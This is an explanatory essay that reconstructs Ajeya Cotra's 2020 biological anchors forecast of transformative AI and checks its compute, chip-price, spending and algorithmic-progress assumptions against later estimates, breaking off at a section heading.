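# The 2020 biological anchors report on AI timelines: how the forecast has held up

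## What the 2020 report forecast and what would count as a hit

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), usually called "Bio Anchors", is a draft report on when artificial intelligence might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra was then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker that funds work on the risks of advanced AI, among other things. She used biological quantities, such as the computation of a human brain, to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI system with that much impact, and then asked when somebody could afford it. The report's best-known result is a median date of about 2050.

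In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra recalled doing most of the work between about May 2019 and July 2020. That period began three months after OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 and ended a month after it released GPT-3. The project came out of discussions with two technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, though Cotra wrote that the conclusions were her own. After an internal review, she posted the report on the forum LessWrong on 18 September 2020 as *Draft report on AI timelines*.

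Cotra called the draft report a work in progress that did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. In the LessWrong post, she described the particular estimates as "very much in flux" and asked readers not to share single graphs on social media. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, put the report's length at over 200 pages with appendices. Cotra also released the model as code and as a spreadsheet with "best guess", "conservative" and "aggressive" settings, so that readers could enter their own numbers. The figures people quote as the Bio Anchors forecast come from the best-guess setting or from Cotra's rounding of it.

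Open Philanthropy wanted a date to help it decide how to spend its money. Cotra said on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP in 2021 that the most important threshold was whether there was a plausible case, "tens of percent", for transformative AI within 10 to 20 years. If there was, the organisation would put more money into AI risk and could be choosier about how to spend it, since current institutions and designs might well be the ones that mattered. If she had found no plausible case for the next 30 years, slower projects, such as work with high school students, would have looked better. The year 2036, which appears in every summary of the report, comes from a 2016 claim by Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Cotra wanted to check that claim.

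### What "transformative" means, and how to count computation

Cotra defined transformative AI (TAI) by its effect, as software of any kind with at least "as profound an impact on the world's trajectory as the Industrial Revolution". She quantified that impact using the yearly growth of gross world product, the total output of the world economy, which rose tenfold from about 0.1% before 1700 to about 1% after 1850. The world economy now grows by 2 to 3% a year, so TAI would have to bring growth to 20 or 30%, enough to double the economy in a little under four years at the lower rate or less than three at the higher. Her colleague Tom Davidson used the same growth figure when he cited her draft in Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*.

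This is a very high bar, and it differs from the more familiar bar of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Cotra described to Filan as a program that matches human performance at every task people can do. A system with gaps in its abilities could fall short of AGI and still transform the economy. A company could also announce AGI in a year when world output grew by 3%. Commentators often use "AGI" and "transformative AI" interchangeably, but scoring the forecast requires keeping them separate.

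Cotra's definition requires that the software be able to produce that growth if people use it everywhere it would be profitable. On a strict reading, a program could count as transformative even if law, habit or a shortage of electricity held actual growth to 4%, so growth statistics alone would not show whether a program qualified.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. Training is the long automated process of trial, error and adjustment that gives a neural network its abilities. The totals are so large that researchers compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Two quantities three orders of magnitude apart differ by a factor of 1,000.

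Cotra used AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, as a reference point for large training runs. Training it took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. The estimates for TAI to which she gave the most weight had medians from about 10³¹ to about 10³⁸ FLOP, which is nearly eight to nearly fifteen orders of magnitude more. Across all the hypotheses in the model, the plausible range covered about 22 orders of magnitude.

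### The probabilities, and why the median has several dates

In 2020, Cotra estimated about a 15% chance of TAI by 2036 and a 50% chance by about 2050, her median date. Her 2022 update gave two more probabilities from the 2020 forecast, 10% by about 2032 and 60% by about 2064. That left about a 40% chance that TAI would arrive after 2064 or never.

Other writers report different dates for what is supposedly the same forecast. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) gives 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) gives more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

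The difference comes partly from rounding and partly from a distinction between the model's output and Cotra's summary of it. For each year, the spreadsheet calculates the chance that the training compute for TAI will be affordable. Rose Hadshar, in an analysis with the Forecasting Research Institute, reported that this chance was about 46% by 2050 on the best-guess settings. The curve rises by roughly two percentage points a year on average between 2032 and 2050, so it should cross 50% at around 2052, which is Alexander's date. Cotra's rounded bottom line is 2050. She later said that it appears on pages 14 to 16 of the report's fourth part and that it had been close to her overall view.

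Two years make little difference in a distribution this wide. The gap between when TAI becomes affordable to train and when it arrives could matter more. Cotra told Filan that she used affordability as a proxy for arrival, and that the proxy could be wrong in either direction. TAI might come sooner if a set of specialised systems, perhaps with some hand-written programming, transformed the economy before anyone could afford to train a single model able to do so. It might come later if developers had the computation but lacked the data or simulated environments for training.

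### Why the forecast is hard to score

In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander called the report "incredibly prescient" in many ways. He credited Cotra with foreseeing the present AI boom and being right about the scaling hypothesis, the idea that models grow more capable as developers train them with more computation. But he wrote that the headline prediction, which he described as an AGI timeline centred on the 2050s, "no longer seems plausible".

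The two popular verdicts are compatible, because a forecaster can be right about causes and wrong about dates. A forecaster can also get the date right for bad reasons. Cotra's model compares the cost of a training run with the money available for it. If she had overestimated the required computation by a factor of ten and underestimated the price of computation by the same factor, the two errors would cancel and the date would still come out right.

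A median is also a weak claim about any particular year. Someone whose median is 2050 thinks TAI is about as likely to arrive before 2050 as after it or never, so arrival in 2040 or 2060 would not refute the forecast. Arrival in 2031 would count more against it, since Cotra put only about 10% on dates up to 2032, but a single 10% event would not refute it either. We can check a weather forecaster by taking all the days she gave a 30% chance of rain and counting how many were wet. We can't check a TAI forecast this way because TAI will arrive at most once.

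Transformative AI has not clearly arrived, since world output is growing at far less than 20% a year. Anyone who says today that Cotra's 2050 forecast was wrong is comparing it with newer forecasts, which may well be better informed, rather than with an outcome.

Karnofsky argued in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the model was valuable for setting rough limits on the plausible dates. According to his earlier summary, Cotra expected the model to be too aggressive over the next few years, too conservative more than 50 years out, and most useful in between. This caveat makes the forecast less definite, but it also implies that the model's probabilities for the first few years should have been somewhat too high.

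### Four tests

The quickest way to test the report is to check its forecasts of the price of computation, the spending on the largest training run and the rate at which better algorithms would reduce the computation needed. Researchers can estimate all of these now, though Hadshar pointed out that some of the long-range comparisons will stay open until 2100. Cotra considered the hardware price forecasts the most likely of all her numbers to be "knowably mistaken", and wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends". This test leaves out the most uncertain input, the amount of computation TAI requires, which nobody can measure until somebody has trained such a system. Good forecasts of chip prices would not make up for a bad estimate of that amount.

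Most people who ask whether the forecast was a hit are asking about the date. Judging that requires TAI to have arrived, a rule for recognising it, and a limit on how far from 2050 still counts as a hit. Any limit is somewhat arbitrary, but one reasonable choice is the period from about 2032 to about 2064, to which Cotra gave half of her probability. Arrival in that period would be unsurprising on her 2020 view, and earlier arrival would mean that she had put most of her probability too late.

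For Open Philanthropy's purposes, however, the number that mattered was the 15% by 2036, so the probability she placed on early arrival needs a separate test. If TAI comes by 2036, she will have done better than a forecaster who gave it 1% and worse than one who gave it 50%. Her 15% was also above Karnofsky's 10%, so it supported spending money early, and a funder who acted on it would have been preparing for an early arrival even while thinking it improbable. A fair rule must also penalize forecasters who give a high probability to an early arrival that doesn't happen.

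The last test is how the report did against other forecasts made at the same time. Cotra told Filan that people who talked about timelines before her report tended to fall into two camps. One expected human-level machines any day now, because computers as powerful as a brain were getting cheap. The other thought that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, could not get there, and put the event perhaps 70 years away. She wanted a distribution with a single hump between them. A fair comparison uses forecasts that such people made in 2020 about an event of similar size. Someone who named 2030 in 2025 had five more years of evidence, and someone who forecast AGI was often forecasting an easier event. Few forecasts match hers in both date and event, so this test is hard to run.

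### A worked example

The logarithmic score is a standard way to put a number on the last two tests. A forecaster gives a probability to an event, and once the outcome is known, her score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened:

score = log₂(probability given to the actual outcome)

The best score is 0, which a forecaster gets by giving the right answer a probability of 100%. The less probability she gives it, the more negative her score. Under this rule, her expected score is highest when she states the probability she believes.

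One reader went through the best-guess output year by year and found a 5.23% probability that TAI would be affordable by 2028, 9.13% by 2031 and 10.64% by 2032. If TAI arrives in 2031, the model scores log₂(0.0913), or about −3.45. A hypothetical forecaster who in 2020 had said 50% by that year would score log₂(0.5), or −1. The forecaster scores 2.45 higher for having given the outcome about five and a half times as much probability. If anything, this calculation makes the model's score too high, because a company still has to build and train the system after it can pay for it.

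A dismissive forecaster who had said 1% in 2020 would score about −6.64. On this outcome, the model scores far below the bold forecaster, but its lead over the dismissive one is even larger.

If 2031 ends without TAI, the model scores about −0.14, because it gave that outcome 90.87%, and the rival scores −1. The model wins, but by only 0.86. Given the margins in the two cases, the forecasts do equally well on average if the true chance of TAI by 2031 is about 26%. Someone who thinks the chance was lower than that, judged on what people could know in 2020, should prefer the model's 9% to the rival's 50%, even if TAI arrives in 2031.

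## How the model turns brain estimates into a date

Every probability in the 2020 forecast comes from comparing two amounts of computation. The amount needed to train a transformative model starts out enormous and falls as researchers find better algorithms. The amount that the best-funded developer can buy rises as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. The model makes this comparison for each year from 2025 to 2100, and transformative AI becomes affordable in the year when the rising amount passes the falling one:

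required FLOP = FLOP required with 2020 algorithms ÷ gains from better algorithms since then

affordable FLOP = FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the largest training run

Forecasters can extend past trends in algorithmic progress, chip prices and spending, but they have no past trend to extend for the FLOP required with 2020 algorithms. Cotra defined this quantity as the computation that would be enough if researchers had only the architectures and training methods of 2020, plus two to five years to design the training run.

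Cotra used the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI model. Epoch AI called the brain a "proof of concept" that some amount of computation can produce a general intelligence. Training a brain could mean one person growing up or the whole history of animals with nervous systems, and the two amounts of computation differ by about 17 orders of magnitude. Cotra built six estimates, the biological anchors, and gave each a probability distribution and a weight. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, would discard the anchors completely.

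### A neural network the size of a brain

Three of the anchors, which together have 65% of the weight, assume a neural network roughly as powerful as a brain. Cotra's central estimate for the brain was 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She added one order of magnitude because the network designs of 2020 seemed somewhat less efficient than biological ones, so the model would need about 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person handles in one second, which for a language model is about three or four words. With this unit, the estimate of a model's size does not depend on how fast it runs.

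Cotra next estimated the number of parameters, the values in a network that training adjusts. Typical networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time data passes through them. She used the firing rates of synapses, the speed of human speech and typing, and human reaction times to guess that a transformative model would need between 0.1 and 10 such passes per second. Multiplying the ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She chose a ratio of about 30, which implies about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly below the number of synapses in a human brain.

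A network with more parameters needs more training data. Cotra took the relationship from experiments on existing networks and put it into this formula:

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^*α*

Here *F* is FLOP per subjective second and *P* is the number of parameters. *K* × *P*^*α* is the number of data points the model needs, and *H*, the effective horizon length, is how many subjective seconds each data point lasts. In her worked example, *K* is 1,700 and *α* is 0.8, so a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points, or roughly two per parameter.

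The worked example is a much smaller model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. Cotra assumed a horizon of one hour, since people need a few hours to get good at a new game. She assumed the model would fall between a bee's brain and a mouse's, with 3 × 10⁹ parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. The formula gives about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have cost around $200 million in 2020. She concluded that nobody had built such a model, unsurprisingly, because it would have been expensive and not very valuable.

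### Effective horizon length

Effective horizon length is roughly how much experience a model must process before anyone can tell whether a small change to it was an improvement. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback on every word, so its horizon is about a second. If a model spends several subjective years trying to prove a theorem or write a novel, and a person judges only the result, the horizon is several years.

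Training FLOP is proportional to horizon length. For the brain-sized network, a one-second horizon gives about 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, and a one-year horizon gives about 2 × 10³⁸. Cotra called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and considered every value from one second to several years plausible. She also thought differing intuitions about it explained much of the disagreement over timelines among the people she had talked to.

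Cotra's case for long horizons starts from how slowly neural networks learn. Professional StarCraft players train for a few years, while AlphaStar trained on 400,000 subjective years of play. GPT-3 processed about 3,000 years of human reading and was still much less useful than a person in nearly every job that involves language. A single model that transformed the economy would probably have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as people do. Cotra doubted that researchers could write a learning algorithm that efficient by hand. She expected them to use meta-learning, in which ordinary training searches for a model with its own, better way of learning.

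Natural selection similarly shaped how well animals learn. A difference in learning ability between two animals took about a generation, often months or years, to show up in their number of offspring. Cotra therefore treated a horizon of months or years as a "naive" default for meta-learning.

She also gave several reasons why the horizon might be much shorter. People can reward a model immediately for behaviour that they expect to pay off later, much as parents reward a child for brushing her teeth. Developers might train a model on short steps of reasoning and chain those steps together to make long decisions. Skills learned on short tasks might carry over to longer ones, or the long-term part of a task might be so simple that a model needs few examples to learn it. OpenAI's Dota 2 system was trained with a horizon of about two minutes, but it beat people at a game that lasts about 20 minutes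 because it excelled at fast combat, which made up for its mediocre strategy.

Most tasks mix skills that take different lengths of time, and the effective horizon depends heavily on the mixture. In one simple version of the mixture, a fraction *q* of the training data goes to the shortest skills, the same fraction of what remains goes to skills that take about ten times as long, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is about 15 minutes if *q* is 0.8 and about 4.4 years, more than 100,000 times as long, if *q* is 0.2. In 2020, nobody knew which value was closer to the truth, or whether the simple version described real training.

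Cotra handled this uncertainty by splitting the range into three anchors, each covering three orders of magnitude:

- The short-horizon anchor runs from 1 second to about 17 minutes, with a median of 32 seconds.
- The medium-horizon anchor runs from 17 minutes to about 12 days, with a median of nearly nine hours.
- The long-horizon anchor runs from about 12 days to 32 years, with a median of about one year.

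She then ran the formula over probability distributions for all the inputs, which gave medians of about 10³¹, 3 × 10³⁴ and 10³⁸ FLOP for the short, medium and long horizons. Multiplying the central values by hand gives about 20 times the short-horizon median and about twice the long-horizon one. These differences are small compared with the seven orders of magnitude between the short and long medians.

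### The genome, a lifetime and evolution

The genome anchor uses the same formula and the same brain-like speed of 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, but far fewer parameters. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, so Cotra assumed about 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters. The idea is that evolution searched through compact genomes that could each grow a brain, rather than through all possible brains, and that researchers might do the same. Since this search resembles evolution, she assumed a horizon of 1 to 32 years. The median estimate was 3 × 10³³ FLOP.

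She did not think that researchers could design such a network quickly, because each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations per second, compared with a handful in ordinary networks. She found it more plausible to read the genome's size as a hint about how much of an ordinary network's training would need long horizons. But the video game example counted against that reading too. If the number of data points depended on the size of a mouse's genome, which is about as large as a human's, the game-learning model would have cost under $3 million in 2020. Yet researchers had tried and failed to build models that learn this way.

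For the lifetime anchor, Cotra skipped the formula and multiplied the brain's speed by the time it takes a person to reach peak productivity, which she put at a billion seconds, or about 32 years:

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

The brain's estimated computation from birth to adulthood is only about ten times what it took to train AlphaStar. Cotra multiplied this estimate by 1,000, a figure she called somewhat arbitrary, partly because babies may be born with useful expectations about faces, objects and language that a network would have to learn. Existing models also needed far more data than people do. GPT-3's training text amounted to about 100 lifetimes of reading. Finally, Paul Christiano compared human inventions with their natural counterparts and found that the inventions tended to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture.

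Even after that adjustment, the lifetime anchor implied a good chance that companies could already have trained transformative AI. Cotra thought that if they could have, some company would have done it, or at least earned a great deal from a weaker version. In all the anchors, she therefore ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP, the amount used to train AlphaStar. She also reduced the probability of requirements between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP, reducing it less towards the top of that range. These changes removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and moved its median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP. The short-horizon anchor lost about 10%, and the others hardly changed.

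The evolution anchor is an estimate of all the computation that nervous systems have performed since they first appeared. Cotra put that at about 10¹⁶ seconds ago, or several hundred million years. Tiny animals make up most of the total, so she used the nematode, a small worm, as the average ancestor:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals alive at a time × 10⁴ FLOP per second each = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The evolution anchor's estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP leaves out the animals' environment, which would also have to be simulated to rerun evolution on a computer. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects estimates of how much compute that would add. The forecaster Nuño Sempere's figures range from about 5 × 10²⁷ to at least 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is negligible next to 10⁴¹. Simulating every molecule on Earth, however, would take about 10⁶⁰ FLOP.

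Another approach starts from the sunlight that reached Earth and converts its energy into FLOP. Ege Erdil assumed the theoretical limit of efficiency and got about 10⁴⁵. Ahuja and Schmidt got 6 × 10⁴⁰ assuming the efficiency of a human brain and 2 × 10⁴⁰ assuming that of a whole human body, both just below Cotra's figure. Their results support the arithmetic, but they don't show that developers would need anything like as much computation as evolution used. Cotra thought developers could probably use less, because natural populations were far larger than an efficient search would need and survival is a noisy test of intelligence.

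### The weights

Cotra assigned the weights by judgement, starting with the evolution anchor, which required the most computation. She thought there was a 90% chance that this amount or less would be enough, leaving 10% for the possibility that none of the anchors would suffice. She could see a case for 75% instead of 90%, but not for 50% or lower. She gave an 80% chance that the long-horizon anchor's amount or less would be enough. She regarded long horizons as a somewhat conservative default because they required no clever shortcut in training.

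Cotra gave a total weight of 35% to the lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors, which needed less compute but would be right only if something went unexpectedly well. The medium-horizon anchor got the largest share, 30%, because she found it easier to believe that shortcuts would cut the horizon from months to hours than from months to seconds.

The weights are therefore opinions, although Cotra checked them against what existing models could do. Under her framework, the models of 2020 should have been much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, which she thought was not obviously wrong.

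She also gave each anchor its own rate of algorithmic progress and a limit on how far that progress could go by 2100. For every anchor, she assumed that the computation needed for training would take longer to halve than the roughly 16 months one study had found for image classifiers.

| Anchor | Median FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Weight | Requirement halves every | Largest possible reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
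| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 3.5 years | 100 times |
| Short-horizon network | 10³¹ | 20% | 3 years | 100 times |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 3 years | 1,000 times |
| Medium-horizon network | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2 years | 1,000 times |
| Long-horizon network | 10³⁸ | 15% | 2 years | 10,000 times |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2 years | 100,000 times |
| None of these suffices | no estimate | 10% | none | none |

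Epoch AI's 2022 summary swaps two of these weights, giving 15% to short horizons and 20% to long ones.

Anchors that require more compute have more room for improvement in this scheme, so the anchors move closer together over time. Their medians span 13 orders of magnitude in 2020 and 10 once every anchor has reached its limit of improvement.

### Working out a crossing year

To estimate how much compute a project could afford, the model starts with 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2020, which Cotra considered optimistic even for a well-run project. This figure doubles every 2.5 years, up to a maximum of 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar.

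In the model, the largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025. AlphaStar had cost around $1 million, so this assumed a roughly thousandfold increase within a few years. Epoch AI explained that Cotra expected spending to grow rapidly until 2025 and more slowly afterwards. From 2025, spending doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the gross domestic product (GDP) of the world's largest economy, a ceiling she based on megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. That economy grows by 3% a year, so the ceiling rises too. American GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020, which puts the ceiling at about $210 billion in 2020 and $380 billion in 2040.

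These numbers are enough to find a date for the medium-horizon anchor by hand. Its requirement starts at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP in 2020 and halves every two years until about 2040, when it levels off at 3 × 10³¹ FLOP.

| Year | FLOP per dollar | Largest training run | Affordable FLOP | Required FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | $1 billion | 4 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10³³ |
| 2030 | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | $5.7 billion | 9 × 10²⁷ | 9 × 10³² |
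| 2035 | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | $32 billion | 2 × 10²⁹ | 1.7 × 10³² |
| 2040 | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | $180 billion | 4.6 × 10³⁰ | 3 × 10³¹ |
| 2044 | 7.8 × 10¹⁹ | $430 billion (at the ceiling) | 3.3 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10³¹ |

The lines cross in 2044. In 2025, the developer is short by a factor of about 13 million. Over the next 19 years, cheaper chips shrink the gap by a factor of about 190, better algorithms by about 180, and larger budgets by about 430. No single trend dominates, so a forecaster who got one of them badly wrong could still come fairly close to the right year.

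This calculation uses hard limits. If algorithmic progress slowed down gradually as it approached its limit, the lines would cross later.

An error in the required FLOP also shifts the forecast date. While all three trends are running, the gap between required and affordable computation shrinks tenfold about every 2.4 years. By the early 2040s, the medium-horizon anchor has reached its limit on algorithmic progress and spending has hit its ceiling. After that, affordable computation grows only through cheaper chips and a growing economy, and another tenfold gain takes about 7.5 years. If the requirement were ten times higher than Cotra estimated, the crossing year would move from 2044 to about 2051, and if it were ten times lower, with the same limit on algorithmic progress, to about 2039.

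### From six anchors to one curve

The same arithmetic gives a crossing year for the median of each of the other anchors: about 2028 for the lifetime anchor, 2036 for the short-horizon anchor, 2043 for the genome anchor, 2063 for the long-horizon anchor and 2078 for the evolution anchor. The short- and long-horizon anchors are 27 years apart, although they describe the same brain-sized network and differ mainly in how much time passes before the network gets feedback.

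Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* offers a rough cross-check. It assumes faster growth in the computation used for the largest training run, but no algorithmic progress. On those assumptions, the largest run passes the lowest anchor around August 2030, three of the six by 2050, and all six by 2080. In the hand calculation, it passes four by 2050 and all six by 2078.

Crossing years for medians are not yet a forecast, because each anchor is a wide distribution. When affordable computation reaches an anchor's median, there is a 50% chance, if that anchor is right, that it is enough. The model therefore adds up the anchors for each year:

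chance that TAI is affordable = sum over the anchors of (weight × chance that the affordable FLOP is enough under that anchor)

In 2044, the medium-horizon anchor has just reached its median, so it contributes about half of its 30% weight, or 15 percentage points. The genome anchor contributes a little over half of its 10%. The short-horizon and lifetime anchors are past their medians and together contribute between 12.5 and 25 points. The long-horizon and evolution anchors have not reached theirs and together contribute at most 12.5 points. The total probability must therefore be between about 33% and 58%.

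If each anchor were a single number instead of a distribution, the total probability in 2044 would be 65%. The width of the distributions moves some of that probability earlier, which is why the model assigns some probability to transformative AI in the 2020s, but it moves much of it later. Epoch AI reported that the full calculation gives about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

The curve cannot rise above 90%, because Cotra assumed that if even the evolution anchor was too low, nobody would develop transformative AI this century. She called that assumption somewhat conservative. It accounts for 10 percentage points of the 22% chance that transformative AI is not developed by 2100. Most of the rest comes from the high-compute ends of the long-horizon and evolution anchors.

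The median therefore comes from combining the anchors. No single anchor has 2050 or 2052 as its central date, at least on the hand calculation. A reader who was sure about horizon length would have a much narrower forecast than Cotra's and probably a different median. Karnofsky thought the many assumptions and uncertain estimates made the method less reliable, but he still found it the most informative forecast of transformative AI available.

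### What the model leaves out

The model uses the date when training transformative AI becomes affordable as a proxy for when it arrives, so it leaves out the time needed to build the training environments, run the training and put the result to use. Long horizons make training harder because a data point lasting one subjective year would take a year to collect at human speed. Cotra expected developers to have to run the network thousands of times faster than that, too fast for people to supply more than a tiny proportion of the feedback.

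The model does not allow for shocks or regulation either. Epoch AI noted that the report ignores new kinds of hardware, such as optical computers, and outside events that could delay development. A hardware breakthrough would make the model's dates too late, and a war that cut off the supply of chips would make them too early. Cotra called the model too aggressive in the near term because of unforeseen bottlenecks of this kind. She called it too conservative in the long term because researchers would probably find routes that do not depend on scaling up the methods of 2020.

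The weights on the anchors also stay almost fixed over time, although the reasons for expecting shorter horizons depend on techniques that would take years to develop. Cotra wrote that these techniques could more plausibly bring horizons down to a few minutes in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. She added that a more accurate model would give short horizons more probability as time went on. That change would move some probability to earlier dates.

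The model also has no term for AI that speeds up AI research. In the model, algorithms improve and chip prices fall at fixed rates, and the economy grows by 3% a year throughout. AI systems that are not yet transformative could still help design chips, find better algorithms or earn money for larger training runs. Each of these would make the crossing year earlier, and they could reinforce one another.

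## Measured spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress against the forecast

Cotra forecast a $1 billion training run in 2025 at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, or 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Her forecast was only about 20% below that estimate, even though it was for a run about 3,000 times as large as AlphaStar's.

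The match between forecast and actual computation is partly luck. Cotra underestimated how much computation developers would get per dollar and overestimated how much they would spend, and the two errors almost cancelled.

### Chip prices and the cost of the largest run

Cotra found the price error herself. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, she wrote that her 2020 figure of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar should have been "nearly 10x larger". Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, quotes her three reasons. Cotra had priced computation on Nvidia's V100 chip, but the newer A100 delivered two to three times as much per dollar. She had used the public rental price, and big companies pay two to three times less than that. She had also assumed that developers would get about a third of a chip's theoretical speed, when they were soon getting about half. Multiplying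 the middle values gives the correction:

2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5 ≈ 9.4

With Cotra's doubling time of 2.5 years, the corrected figure for 2025 is 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. At that price, $1 billion would have bought nearly eight times Epoch AI's estimate of the computation used to train Grok 4.

Spending grew more slowly than Cotra expected. She had forecast a $20 million training run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021, with the cost doubling about every six months on the way to $1 billion. According to Hadshar, Epoch AI's estimate in 2023 for the most expensive run so far was less than $100 million. Epoch AI estimated that the run for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, cost about $400 million.

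If Grok 4 cost about as much as GPT-4.5, xAI got roughly 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, three times Cotra's original forecast for 2025 and a third of her corrected one. In that case, her spending forecast was 2.5 times too high. If xAI instead paid Cotra's corrected price, the run cost about $130 million, and her spending forecast was nearly eight times too high. Part of this range may come from accounting, since some prices per FLOP leave out the networking, buildings and electricity that a developer also pays for.

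Cotra's $1 billion forecast was too high for the cost of a single training run, which is the measure her model uses. It would be far too low as a forecast of what a leading company would be willing to spend on computation in a year. OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computation in 2024, so a final run of $400 million would be only around 5% of that year's total.

The two errors stop cancelling later in the forecast, because spending in the model eventually reaches its ceiling of 1% of GDP whatever its level in 2025, while the price error remains. With the corrected price and the report's original spending path, the hand calculation for the medium-horizon anchor gives a crossing year of about 2040 instead of 2044.

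Cotra did better on the rate at which computation gets cheaper. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) estimated that the graphics processing units (GPUs) used to train neural networks would take about 17 years to become ten times cheaper per operation for 32-bit arithmetic, 10 years for 16-bit arithmetic, and 5 years for a 16-bit operation that multiplies and adds in one step. Her doubling time of 2.5 years means a tenfold gain in a little over eight years, which is inside that range. She noticed that prices had been falling more slowly since 2008, but she didn't want to project a decade of slow progress over a much longer period.

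Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* gives a doubling time of 2.3 years for 91 data points on 16-bit performance and 2.95 years for the best GPUs of their time. Cotra's figure lies between the two. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) puts the doubling time at 2.3 years for chip speed but 4 years for memory capacity and bandwidth. A chip sits idle when data doesn't arrive fast enough, so a developer may not get the full benefit of cheaper arithmetic.

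Updating Cotra's assumption about training data moves the forecast later, the opposite of the price correction. She assumed that a network with *P* parameters needs data in proportion to *P*^0.8. The Chinchilla paper (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) found that the most efficient amount of data grows in direct proportion to *P*. A reader commenting on Cotra's 2022 update quoted a ratio of about 30 data points per parameter. At that ratio, her brain-sized network needs about 14 times as much training as in her worked example, and the medium-horizon crossing moves from 2044 to about 2052. Another reader objected that a more efficient way of training models is hardly a reason to expect them later. Cotra's conclusion depends on fixing the network at the size of a brain, and a smaller network with more data might do as well.

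### One study of image classifiers

Cotra's forecast missed most badly on algorithmic progress, the input she had researched least. Her main source was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. Their baseline was AlexNet, which set a new standard in 2012 for labelling photographs from the ImageNet collection. They took six leading image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019, trained each one until it was as accurate as AlexNet, and counted the FLOP this took. EfficientNet-B0, the 2019 model, needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet. On their fitted curve, the computation needed halves about every 16 months.

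A halving time converts into a yearly gain like this:

yearly gain = 2^(12 ÷ halving time in months)

A halving time of 16 months means a gain of about 1.7 times a year. Cotra also cited a finding that software for a standard set of optimisation problems had halved its running time every 13 months for 21 years. She knew of only one other systematic attempt to measure algorithmic progress, Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013). She did not examine it in detail because most of it predated deep learning. Paul Christiano, who knew the results, thought they fitted halving times between 13 and 36 months.

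She then slowed these rates down. Image classification has a simple benchmark, and large groups of researchers can work directly on improving the score. They can't do that for a transformative model, because nobody has one to measure. Progress would have to come indirectly, from methods developed for other tasks, and might also require separate advances in vision, language and the control of movement. She settled on halving times of 2 to 3.5 years, or gains of 1.2 to 1.4 times a year, and wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in this step.

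These were fair reasons for caution, but there were also reasons to adjust the other way. Scott Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress can vary by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. Matching a 2012 classifier was easy by 2019, so most of the obvious ways to save compute had been found, while language models near the frontier still had plenty of inefficiency to remove. Hernandez and Brown had also found faster progress for some game-playing systems and some transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, as a reader of Cotra's 2022 update noted.

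Even if Cotra had used the 16-month figure without adjusting it, she would have assumed a gain of only 1.7 times a year, compared with the estimate of 3 times a year that Alexander takes from Epoch AI.

### How fast algorithms have improved since

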